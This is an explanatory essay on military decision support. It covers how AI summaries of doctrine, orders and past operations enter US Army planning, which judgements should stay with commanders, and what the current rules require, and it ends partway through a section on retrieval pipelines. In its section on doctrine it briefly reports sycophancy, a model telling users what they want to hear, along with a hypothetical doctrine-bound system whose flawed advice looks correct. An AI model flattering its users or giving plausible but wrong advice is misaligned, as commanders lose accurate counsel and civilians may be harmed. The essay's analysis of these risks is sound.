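# Keeping military decisions with human commanders when AI summarises doctrine, policy and past data

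## How a headquarters decides and what AI now does there

A military headquarters consists of a commander, who has the authority to decide and is accountable for the result, and a staff of officers and specialists who gather information, prepare options and write orders. Staffs have long used decision support systems, software that gives a person information, options or recommendations to accept or reject. Since about 2025, many of these systems have contained a large language model, an AI system that learns from text and produces text in response to requests. An officer can ask one what a long regulation permits, or how the last ten operations of a certain type went, and read an answer in seconds. The US Army publishes its planning method step by step, which makes it possible to see where such an answer enters a decision and who could catch an error in it.

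### From mission to order

The Army uses a seven-step method called the military decision-making process. Army doctrine, as reprinted by the commercial publisher The Lightning Press, defines it as an iterative method for understanding the situation and the mission, developing a course of action and producing a plan or order. A course of action is one complete option for carrying out the mission, which the staff prepares for comparison with others.

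1. **Receipt of mission.** An order arrives from the headquarters above. The staff works out how much time it has and sends a short warning order so that units below can start getting ready.
2. **Mission analysis.** The staff lists the tasks that the order states or implies, the limits on what the unit may do, the facts, the assumptions and the risks. The commander decides what the problem is and states an intent.
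3. **Course of action development.** Planners build several options.
4. **Course of action analysis.** The staff plays each option through against what the enemy, the weather or plain bad luck might do to it.
5. **Course of action comparison.** The staff weighs the options against criteria that it fixed earlier.
6. **Course of action approval.** The commander picks one, amends one or sends the staff back to work.
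7. **Orders production.** The staff writes the order, issues it and hands the plan to the people who will run it.

Staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the intelligence, terrain, supply and unit information that bears on a decision, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Each staff section therefore keeps a running estimate, a constantly updated judgement of what its field means for the mission, and the commander decides from those judgements. A headquarters also has limited time to plan. Under the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, it may use only a third of the available time and must leave the rest to the units below it. The full process is slow, and the doctrine in Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* allows commanders to abbreviate steps when they are short of time.

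The commander sees a filtered picture with or without AI. A team from the US Army War College, writing in War Room (2026), describes staff officers under time pressure who choose more or less arbitrarily which data to include, and commanders who then receive polished products that hide those choices. It is therefore fair to compare an AI summary with one written by a tired officer. The difference is that the commander can ask the officer what he left out and why.

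### Doctrine guides, orders bind, records inform

The material that a staff works from falls into three kinds, and they bind the commander very differently.

Doctrine is a force's published principles for how it operates. It is "authoritative but requires judgment in application", according to the Defense Department dictionary entry reproduced in Navy Warfare Development Command's *Doctrine* (2001). The same briefing quotes a naval officer, Knox, who argued in 1915 that doctrine lets subordinate commanders act promptly and as their superior intends without referring each decision upward. On that view, doctrine exists to make room for the judgement of the commander on the spot, who should have a reason for departing from it but doesn't need permission.

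Policy and orders leave much less room for judgment than doctrine does. If a theatre commander orders that no convoy may move after dark, every headquarters under that commander must comply until someone with the authority lifts the order or grants an exception. Rules of engagement are orders of this kind that state when and how troops may use force. A subordinate who thinks such a rule is wrong for the case at hand can ask for an exception, but asking takes time away from planning. Standing guidance is the doctrine, policy, orders and rules of engagement that were in force before the present problem arose.

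Records of past operations are evidence, often thin, and have no authority. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data about combat is scarce, that deception and the placement of sensors skew it, and that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. CSET also separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people. A planner can use past trips to estimate fairly well how much fuel a loaded truck burns on a mountain road. Predicting whether somebody will block that road tomorrow means predicting what people will do, and CSET thinks some of that uncertainty will remain however good the system is.

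A language model can summarise doctrine, policy and past data in the same even tone. The War College team found that models blended doctrinal terms with commentary and gave confident but wrong descriptions of Army processes. The team's article gives no error counts, and the team is arguing for a rival design that would use formal logic to retrieve facts from trusted sources, so the article is evidence that these errors occur but says little about how often. Even a rare error could matter. If a summary changes "should" to "must", the commander could mistake a recommendation for a requirement, and if it describes a prohibited action as one that "convoys usually avoid", the commander could think the action is allowed.

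### One brigade's use of AI, step by step

In an account for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, three captains on the staff of the 3rd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, describe how they used AI tools throughout the process during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana.

When the division's order arrived, the brigade's staff fed it to a tool that listed the stated and implied tasks, the constraints, the command relationships and the deadlines. The brigade sent its warning order within an hour. For mission analysis, a different tool turned the documents into a structured draft. Officers then validated the tasks and judged the assumptions and risks themselves.

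The staff stopped using the AI tools when they reached course of action development. The plans officer built the options by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer. Later, the brigade's executive officer had one of the tools generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early, and took them into the staff's synchronisation meeting.

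The captains thought the most important use of AI was in writing the order. The plans officer talked through the whole operation for twenty minutes while software transcribed him, and thirty minutes later the staff had a first draft in the Army's format. As the plan changed, AI kept the timelines and task lists consistent with one another. The brigade produced three complete orders in roughly 23 hours each. Throughout, humans set the intent, accepted risk, authorised fires and signed the orders.

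The account is useful but limited. The captains describe their own unit, without a second brigade or a manual run for comparison. They report wrong unit names, reversed phase lines, invented control measures that sounded real, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors, but the article could not include errors that nobody noticed. The exercise also took place on unclassified networks, with a working connection and no enemy trying to cut it.

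The line the brigade drew at step three also has a gap, because keeping AI away from the options does not keep its mistakes out of them. If the extraction tool misses a constraint at step one, the planners will build options without it, even though they do all of that work themselves. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, writing about staffs in general, warns that early errors become increasingly problematic as planning goes on.

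### What is in service and what is on trial

The brigade chose its own tools, but the Pentagon has also fielded several for everyone. The ones that handle documents are the most widely available.

The Army Enterprise LLM Workspace opened in May 2025, with an AI engine from the company Ask Sage. According to SIGNAL Media's *Army's New AI/LLM Tools Boost Productivity* (2025), Army leaders use it when they have policy questions, such as when they need to triage a new regulation.

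In December 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives about three million military members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. It opened with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department added Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, on 31 August 2026. All three may handle sensitive but not classified data. The department's launch announcement lists planning, policy, logistics and administration among the uses of ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI had already named summarising policy and guidance documents as an intended use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

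More than 1.7 million people had tried GenAI.mil within nine months of its launch, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. That figure counts anyone who has logged in, and many of them may only have wanted help with a memo. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports mixed reviews, including from people who doubted that GenAI.mil improved on older military products such as CamoGPT, NIPRGPT and AskSage. Some service members also disliked how it finds its facts. The Gemini version uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in a document store and gives them to the language model to answer from. By default the store included cached Google search results, which are a questionable source for answers about what an order requires.

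The Maven Smart System, by contrast, fuses intelligence for targeting and runs on classified networks. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the targeting sequence. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite or drone video. When a user selects one, the system proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. In 2024 the system drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. Since then, language models have let users question the data in ordinary language and work with documents they upload. The system also has a "policy library" for deciding what intelligence the United States may share with allies.

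By March 2026 every US combatant command, the top level of operational headquarters, was using Maven, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent budget programme. Maven has run on Anthropic's Claude, but the Pentagon ordered the model's removal after a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on military use. In August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon's actions. CSIS could not say which model would come next. Staff who have learned where one model tends to go wrong will have to learn this again for its successor.

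Agent Network, which the Department of War announced on 25 June 2026, is somewhere between trial and operational use. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, which will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders. MeriTalk reports that the agents are to support operational planning as well as targeting. The department also promises testing "throughout development and fielding", so commanders may be using the system before testing is over. Defense One interviewed a Pentagon security official from outside the programme for *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The official was enthusiastic about agents generally but thought that governing all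 of them would be nearly impossible.

Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's planned system for sharing information across a division, was still a prototype in December 2025. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes exercises in which AI models nominated targets from sensor data and the commander decided whether to fire. The War College team says the project is focusing on targeting and will turn to planning later. Software that drafts whole courses of action, such as the research system COA-GPT or the tool the Air Force tried at Nellis in 2025, is also still being tested.

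AI use is uneven across the seven steps. Document tools are in service for the reading at the start and the writing at the end. In the middle steps, where the headquarters builds and compares its options, AI is mostly experimental outside targeting. The term "course of action" can obscure this. When Pentagon officials say that Maven produces one, they mean a pairing of a target with a unit, a weapon and a line of attack, which covers far less than the complete option an Army planner means.

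### What the claims about speed measure

Nearly every organisation that fields these tools makes a claim about speed.

| Tool | Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Army Enterprise LLM Workspace | Triage of a new regulation takes 35 days on average, against up to 120 before | The Army's chief information officer, to SIGNAL Media |
| Agent Network | Options reach commanders "within seconds" | Department of War |
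| Maven, in exercises of 2023–2024 | About 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war | An assessment that CSIS quotes |
| Maven's language models | Targeting is five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition | An unnamed intelligence official, in a book that CSIS cites |

Most of these figures come from people with a stake in the programme, and some of the comparisons are loose. The Army's official compared the new average with the old maximum. If triage used to take 120 days at worst, it may typically have taken 60, and the gain would be much smaller than it sounds. The Maven comparison was between an exercise and a real war.

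CSIS reports that in the war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. The average doesn't show how long an officer had to look at each target, because many people work in parallel and may have prepared targets before the war began. Neither CSIS nor Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Klare does report that many analysts think review time is shrinking. The strike on a school in Minab on the first day made that worry more urgent, although officials blamed human error and thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

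CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement. That may be true, but the article includes no measurement of either. A headquarters can use the time it saves to decide sooner, which the Pentagon stresses in its announcements, or to think more and decide at the same hour, which the captains at Fort Polk valued.

### A testable meaning for "human-centred"

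The Department of War says that with Agent Network, commanders "remain in charge of every decision". This arrangement is usually called having a human in the loop, which means a person must approve an action before it happens. It is a weak safeguard, because a commander can meet the requirement by approving a recommendation after five seconds, without reading it.

A stricter condition, which an observer could check, is that the commander can understand, question and change the decision, and has time to do so.

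- **Understand.** The commander can explain, away from the screen, why the preferred option is ahead, which order, principle or record each main reason rests on, and what would make the option fail.
- **Question.** The commander can get to the passage or record behind a claim, and can put the claim to someone who knows more than the summary contains.
- **Change.** The commander can amend the option or take another one, and the staff can still turn that choice into orders before the deadline.
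- **Time.** If *u*, *q* and *c* are the minutes that understanding, questioning and changing require, and *T* is the number of minutes between the recommendation and the deadline, then *T* must be at least *u* + *q* + *c*.

In an invented example, a headquarters receives an order at noon to evacuate 600 civilians by road from a town below a damaged dam. The convoy must leave at 06:00 the next day, eighteen hours later. The commander has a third of that time, until 18:00, to choose between a coast road, a valley road and a hill road. The staff's AI tool reads the Army's convoy doctrine, which advises planners to scout the route and keep an alternative ready. It also reads a theatre policy order, which forbids civilian convoys to cross any bridge that engineers have not inspected in the past seven days, and the records of sixty earlier convoys, most of which took the coast road in the dry season.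 The tool ranks the coast road first and gives its reasons in two paragraphs.

Suppose the commander needs 20 minutes to absorb the recommendation, the staff need an hour to check the sources and call the engineers, and changing the route would take 90 minutes of rewriting. These steps total 170 minutes, so the recommendation has to reach the commander by 15:10 to meet an 18:00 deadline. If it arrives at 17:30, a human will still be in the loop, but the decision will not be human-centred because there will be no time to check the sources or change the route.

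Passing this test doesn't guarantee a good choice, because the commander may still trust the tool too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong advice. For example, the commander might send the buses down the coast road because the tool ranked it first, although nobody has inspected its bridge for nine days. It can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when the staff never ask about the bridge on the valley road because no warning appeared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite: rejecting algorithmic advice that is more reliable than one's own judgement. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as far as the available evidence allows. A tester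 can check whether a headquarters does this by placing a known mistake, called a seeded error, in the system's output. The tester might change a bridge's inspection date in the tool's summary and see whether anyone calls the engineers before 18:00.

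## Deciding which judgements stay with the commander

Understanding, questioning and changing one recommendation took 170 minutes in the convoy example, so no headquarters can do this for everything its software produces. Someone has to decide beforehand which judgements the commander makes in person and which tasks the staff may hand to a tool. Writers who want commanders to keep more judgements argue from the nature of doctrine, the limits of past data, legal responsibility, and the way slow human work has restrained war. These arguments apply to different judgements, and better software weakens some of the arguments far more than others.

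### Doctrine and the decision to depart from it

1. A force writes doctrine expecting commanders to depart from it when the situation requires.
2. Whether the situation requires it depends on facts that the writers of the doctrine did not have.
3. A summary of doctrine contains only what those writers put there.
4. So a summary of doctrine cannot tell a commander when to depart from it.

The conclusion follows, but only for a tool that reads nothing but doctrine. The tools now in headquarters also read the day's orders and reports. Suppose engineers warn at 14:00 that the dam may not last until morning. Convoy doctrine advises scouting the route, but three hours of scouting could now lead to more deaths than it prevents, and a model given both the doctrine and the warning may well generate this objection. The model cannot accept the risk of sending 600 people down an unscouted road, so that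 decision has to stay with the commander, though the reason for departing from doctrine can come from anyone on the staff or from the software.

The way developers train a model could still make it a bad guide here. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the think tank IAPS, gives the hypothetical example of a system rewarded in training for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine". Such a system might do badly against an enemy with irregular tactics, because the training data could hardly have included them. This failure would be worrying because the advice would look correct to any officer who compared it with the manual.

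Defenders of AI rightly reply that it can challenge a commander's thinking as well as replace it. Officers who went to the same schools tend to reach for the same answers. A junior officer may also be reluctant to tell a general that the plan is weak, but a model has no career to protect. The executive officer of the brigade at Fort Polk used a model in this way, asking it for awkward questions about a plan that people had made. This benefit is a reason to ask a model for objections to a plan, but not to ask it for the plan itself. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so the staff should request objections explicitly.

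Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, add that if many headquarters rely on similar models, they will also share blind spots. They worry more that commanders will lose skill. They argue that officers learn to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole, an ability the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, by making judgements themselves. A commander who always starts from the tool's answer may therefore lose the ability to see when that answer is wrong. Their argument is mainly theoretical. The US Senate Armed Services Committee also took this worry seriously, proposing in June 2026 that the Pentagon assess what AI does to essential warfighting skills. A headquarters could reasonably keep some tasks in human hands for practice, even where the tool does them well.

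### Past data and an enemy who adapts

CSET's distinction between predicting physical processes and predicting people leads to a second argument.

1. A record of past operations is a guide to the next one only if the conditions behind the record still hold.
2. An enemy who watches what a force does will try to change those conditions.
3. So the frequencies in the record do not justify a prediction of what that enemy will do next.

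Suppose that 48 of the 60 recorded convoys took the coast road and three met a roadblock, about 6 per cent. The other 12 took the hill road and two met one, about 17 per cent. The tool would be right to report that the coast road has been safer. But suppose an armed group has enough people for only one roadblock and has watched buses use the coast road all season. It will put the roadblock there, and the 6 per cent comes from records made before the group began watching. Another hundred records from that time would make the figure more precise but no better a guide to the current risk. The group's choice of road doesn't affect the estimate of how much fuel the buses need on each route.

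The American use of body counts in Vietnam shows how this mistake can occur even with accurate figures. Under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the US military treated the number of enemy dead as a measure of progress. Units had reasons to inflate the count, but even an accurate count would not have measured how long North Vietnam's leaders were willing to keep fighting. That depended on what they wanted from the war and what losses they would accept to get it, which is why Clausewitz called war an act of policy. CSET similarly argues that because combat data is so scarce, traditional intelligence work, which draws on a richer understanding of the context, can be more useful than a current model's forecast.

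None of this shows that people predict enemies well. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and it fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Crew members had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The Navy's formal investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared those reports with the ship's recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Fogarty concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. He thought a captain who had relied on the system's data alone might not have fired.

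The investigation of the Vincennes found nearly the opposite of blind trust in a machine, though people sometimes cite the case as an example of it. It is the best single case against assuming that a human decision is safer. But the system was right about altitude and a radio code, which are physical facts that instruments measure well. The crew went wrong in judging what the aircraft was about to do, which no sensor on the ship measured, and they then misread the facts to fit that judgement.

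Experience may not help much with this either. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy only where the environment is regular and the expert gets practice with feedback. A commander sees few wars, and the enemy tries to be unpredictable. So the argument from past data doesn't justify trusting a commander's hunch over a model. It does justify separating measurements from guesses about intentions on the page, and having a named intelligence officer, who can explain the reasoning, make the guesses.

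### Responsibility and the person who takes the blame

The argument from responsibility starts from the duties that the law of war places on people. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify targets and limit harm to civilians.

1. Whoever decides to use force must judge whether it is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.
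2. Nobody can make that judgement without understanding the case and being able to decide otherwise.
3. Courts, parliaments and superior officers can hold a person to account, but they cannot do this with software.
4. So an identifiable person must actually decide, and a signature under the software's answer is not enough.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, give human beings three roles: catching failures that the system cannot catch, being accountable for the result, and acting as the moral agent. They also hold that, to have enough control over decision support, decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system's inferences are true, form an informed judgement of its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter what the system offers.

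The second premise is disputable, because commanders have always acted on other people's work. A general who approves a fire plan has not checked every grid reference, and his responsibility under military law generally depends on whether he acted reasonably on the information he had. If he may rely on a tired lieutenant's work, it is hard to see why he may not rely on a tool that tests have shown to be more accurate.

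The objection holds for distances, fuel and bridge loads, but not for how much risk to civilians a military gain is worth. No test can show that a tool answers that question accurately, because people who agree on all the facts still disagree about the answer.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a different difficulty in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

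In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is hard to fault as a statement of law. But NOTUS also reports that outdated data may have been why US forces treated the school in Minab as a military facility. If so, the officer who approved the strike may have had no way to see that the data was old. Blaming that officer would satisfy the demand for an identifiable person to hold responsible, but it would not correct the database.

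The expectation of blame also affects what people do. Amoroso and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that an official who overrides a system takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who follows it can blame the AI. Elish's cases suggest that following the system gives less protection from blame than this implies, but an officer who expects that protection will still be slow to object.

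Under the argument from responsibility, naming an accountable person is therefore not enough. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable individual for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and to require careful review of every target and readable records of the system's reasoning. Designating someone without these other measures would create a moral crumple zone, in which that person takes the blame for failures they had little control over. If a commander cannot have real control over a decision, the headquarters should either not use the tool for that decision or hold the people who fielded the tool responsible for its failures.

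### Slowness as a form of restraint

International humanitarian law forbids some attacks and permits others, but it does not generally require anyone to attack. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) makes this the basis of an argument he developed with Yuval Shany.

1. The law sets an upper limit on force and does not require an army to reach it.
2. Armies have stayed below that limit partly because they could find and examine only so many targets.
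3. Decision support systems remove much of that constraint.
4. So unless something else holds armies back, the amount of lawful destruction will grow.

He illustrates the third premise by comparing a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with a system that generates fifty a day, roughly 180 times as many. An essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI lists other sources of restraint, namely respect for life, compassion, and the hope of reconciliation after the war, and notes that people sometimes hold fire for no apparent reason. These restraints can only work if somebody stops to consider the individual case.

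Reporting from Gaza suggests that the Israeli military came to treat the pause for human review as a defect. Anonymous Israeli sources told +972 Magazine, whose articles Amoroso and colleagues rely on, that automation raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day. The officers who reviewed the targets became the bottleneck. One source said that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, and another said that a review could take about twenty seconds. The Israeli military has disputed the magazine's description of these systems.

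Shereshevsky calls his argument theoretical. He leaves open whether an army without such software would destroy much less in a war of deep enmity. He also doubts the common assumption that people approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny, because his own experiment on strike approvals found no automation bias.

An obvious objection is that if an enemy decides in minutes, a headquarters that deliberates for hours may be defeated and lose its own soldiers and the civilians it is protecting. A convoy commander who has not decided by 06:00 has also failed.

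The strength of this reply depends on the source of the time pressure. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish pressure that is inherent in a situation from pressure that an organisation induces. The flight time of a nuclear missile, typically less than thirty minutes, creates inherent pressure. A quota for approved targets creates induced pressure, and a commander can drop it. The claim that speed is necessary is persuasive only when the pressure is inherent, and even then AI may save less time than it appears to. If a system detects an attack *s* minutes sooner but people need *v* extra minutes to verify its alarm, the gain is *s* − *v*. If detection is five minutes faster but verification takes six extra minutes, leaders have one minute less than before. Skipping verification is dangerous because even a highly accurate warning system can produce a rare false alarm, which could start a nuclear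 war.

Shereshevsky and Shany look for ways to restrain strikes that would not depend on the process being slow. One proposal is to presume a strike illegal if a decision support system contributed to it and the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky sees problems with both, because states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and a defender might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. A commander can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by deciding, before the tool produces a list, what the attacks are for and how many would be enough, which reviewing targets one at a time does not require. The argument matters little for the evacuation, where making convoys easier to plan harms nobody.

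### What better models change

Models keep improving, and some of the case for human judgement rests on their mistakes. A simple calculation shows how this part of the case weakens. Let *e* be the share of the tool's recommendations that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong ones that an officer rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that the officer rejects by mistake. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the officer's veto improves results only when

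*e* × *s* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If an officer who can veto the tool's recommendations catches half of its errors, and the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the veto helps as long as the officer wrongly rejects fewer than about 5.6 per cent of the good recommendations. If the tool is wrong only 1 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 0.5 per cent, which would be hard for a tired officer to meet.

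Missing an error and rejecting good advice are seldom equally harmful, however. If missing an error is a hundred times worse, the limit for the better tool rises to about 50 per cent, and even a fairly crude check is worth having. The error rate also has to come from situations like the present one because, as Amoroso and colleagues point out, a good average does not predict what a system will do in a particular case.

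Better AI does not weaken the argument from responsibility. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. The argument from restraint gets stronger as models improve, because a better system finds more lawful targets. Someone who cares only about outcomes can still ask why a human should decide if the machine would kill fewer civilians. The disagreement is then about whether having a person decide matters apart from the results, and no benchmark will settle that. It does not arise in the same way for a fuel estimate or a document search, where a headquarters can use whichever is more accurate, the person or the machine.

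### What the rules require

The main American text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for uses such as defending a base against incoming missiles.

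The directive's policy section does not require a human operator in the loop, although the Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS cited the directive as maintaining that there has always been one. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action can be approved if its design allows the appropriate level of human judgement, but the directive does not specify what level is appropriate.

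Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover decision support at all, and its text mostly supports them. It applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons. However, its glossary lists cueing potential targets to an operator among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive could therefore cover targeting software that is part of a weapon, though it clearly does not cover a tool that summarises convoy policy.

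The remaining commitments are more general. Under the Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles, which the directive reproduces, personnel should exercise appropriate judgement and care with AI of any kind. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", and NATO asks for appropriate judgement and care and clear human responsibility. None of these commitments specifies which tasks a staff officer should keep.

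The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed, is more useful here because it covers decision support as well as weapons. It has no legal force, but it calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits, can make judgements that fit the context, and can reduce the risk of automation bias. Drafts from the UN expert talks in Geneva also include measures against automation bias, but those talks concern lethal autonomous weapons. The UN held separate informal exchanges on military AI in general in June 2026. Human Rights Watch's briefing for those exchanges, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists choosing targets and weighing civilian harm among the decisions in which AI is coming into use.

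The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Anyone who has to comply should check whether a new text has replaced the 2023 version. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", wording that could cover decision support but need not. It also orders a governance policy for AI in national security systems generally. Its clause making commanders accountable for AI use concerns free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, and does not mention judgement over force.

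Congress may go further. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law for military AI as well as autonomous weapons. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and give people a way to intervene. NOTUS reports that the Senate text would forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercise that judgement. This would apply directly to decision support, although the bill does not define that judgement. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The bill's final contents were still undecided in early October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

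### Dividing the work

Until a rule settles which judgements stay with the commander, a headquarters has to decide for itself, preferably before an order arrives. It can take each task in turn (retrieve, summarise, compare, recommend, choose, authorise) and ask four questions about it.

- **Can someone check the output before the deadline?** The check must use something other than the tool, such as the original order or a call to the engineers. If nobody can do this in time, the staff should do the task by hand or leave the output out of the decision.
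- **Can the headquarters reverse what follows from it?** If it can't, a named person should approve the step after the check and before anyone acts.
- **Do values conflict?** If so, the tool may set out the consequences of each option, but the commander decides how much each consequence matters.
- **Is the situation new?** If the records come from different conditions, or people may have adapted to them, they can suggest questions but should not determine the ranking.

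A task can go to the tool, with ordinary spot checks, when someone can check the result, the headquarters can reverse it, no values conflict and the situation is familiar. Authorisation stays with a person whether or not a task meets these conditions, because the argument for keeping it there doesn't depend on the tool being wrong.

Suppose forty of the 600 civilians in the evacuation are hospital patients who may not survive the longer journey by the hill road. The bridge on the coast road is two days past its inspection limit.

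| Task | Checkable in time? | Reversible? | Values conflict? | New situation? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrieve** doctrine, orders and records | Yes, against the headquarters' own list of orders in force | Yes | No | No | The tool searches. The operations officer confirms that the bridge order is there and current |
| **Summarise** them | Yes for the orders, by sample for the sixty records | Yes | Slightly, in what to leave out | No | The tool drafts. An officer reads every binding order in full |
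| **Compare** the three roads | Yes for distance, fuel and bridges, no for the threat | Yes | Yes, in the choice of criteria | Yes, because of the dam | The commander sets the criteria, the tool fills in the physical figures, and the intelligence officer writes the threat estimate |
| **Recommend** a road | Only in part, since the ranking depends on how much each criterion counts | Yes, until 16:30 | Yes, patients against the other passengers | Yes | The staff recommends. The tool lists objections to each road |
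| **Choose** a road | Only in part | With difficulty after 16:30 | Yes | Yes | The commander |
| **Authorise** the move | Yes, for the bridge's status | No, once the buses are on the bridge | Yes | Yes | The commander signs. Only someone with authority over the theatre order can waive the bridge rule |

The 16:30 limit comes from the 90 minutes that the staff need to rewrite the order before 18:00.

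Even retrieval, which looks like the safest task to delegate, can leave out a document that matters. An officer can tell whether a document on the screen is the right one but not whether another is missing, so the check has to start from a separate list of orders in force.

The table also separates two decisions that a single ranking would combine. The coast road might be best for the patients, but the commander has no authority to ignore the inspection rule. The commander can send engineers to the bridge, ask the theatre headquarters for an exception, or take another road. Asking for an exception means telling a superior that the danger from the dam outweighs the danger from the bridge, and the commander should be able to defend that claim personally.

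Whether a judgement is safe to delegate can change during the day. If the telephone line to the engineers fails at 15:00, nobody can check the bridge's status, and a comparison that was safe to delegate at noon is no longer safe. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their people may use decision support, and prepare them to adjust as conditions and tolerance for risk change. For the convoy, the commander could order the staff to treat every uninspected bridge as closed if they cannot reach the engineers by 16:00, regardless of the tool's output.

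## Preparing the doctrine, policy and historical data

A tool that searches doctrine and orders can return only what somebody has loaded into it, and it uses only a small part of that material to answer any one question. Many such tools, including the Gemini version of GenAI.mil, select that part using retrieval-augmented generation. If the bridge order was never loaded, or the tool selects a passage from a convoy manual instead, the answer will omit the rule but read just as smoothly. A headquarters can prevent much of this, but it has to do most of the work before it receives the mission.

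### From a manual to an answer

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a system for the Brazilian Air Force in enough detail to trace how it handles a question. They designed it for image analysts, who identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance photographs by comparing what they see with a technical manual. Security rules forbid sending classified images or doctrine over outside networks, so the whole system runs on local machines without an internet connection. Its first four steps take place before anyone asks a question.

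1. Software cuts each document into chunks of 1,024 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so a chunk of English text would hold about 700 words. Each chunk repeats the last 128 tokens of the one before, so that a sentence at the boundary survives whole in at least one of them.
2. The software deletes chunks that are exact copies of others.
3. For diagrams and tables, one program extracts the lettering and a small AI model writes a description. Both go into the store with the surrounding text.
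4. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of 1,024 numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The index keeps each list with the document's title, an identification number, the page and the type of chunk.
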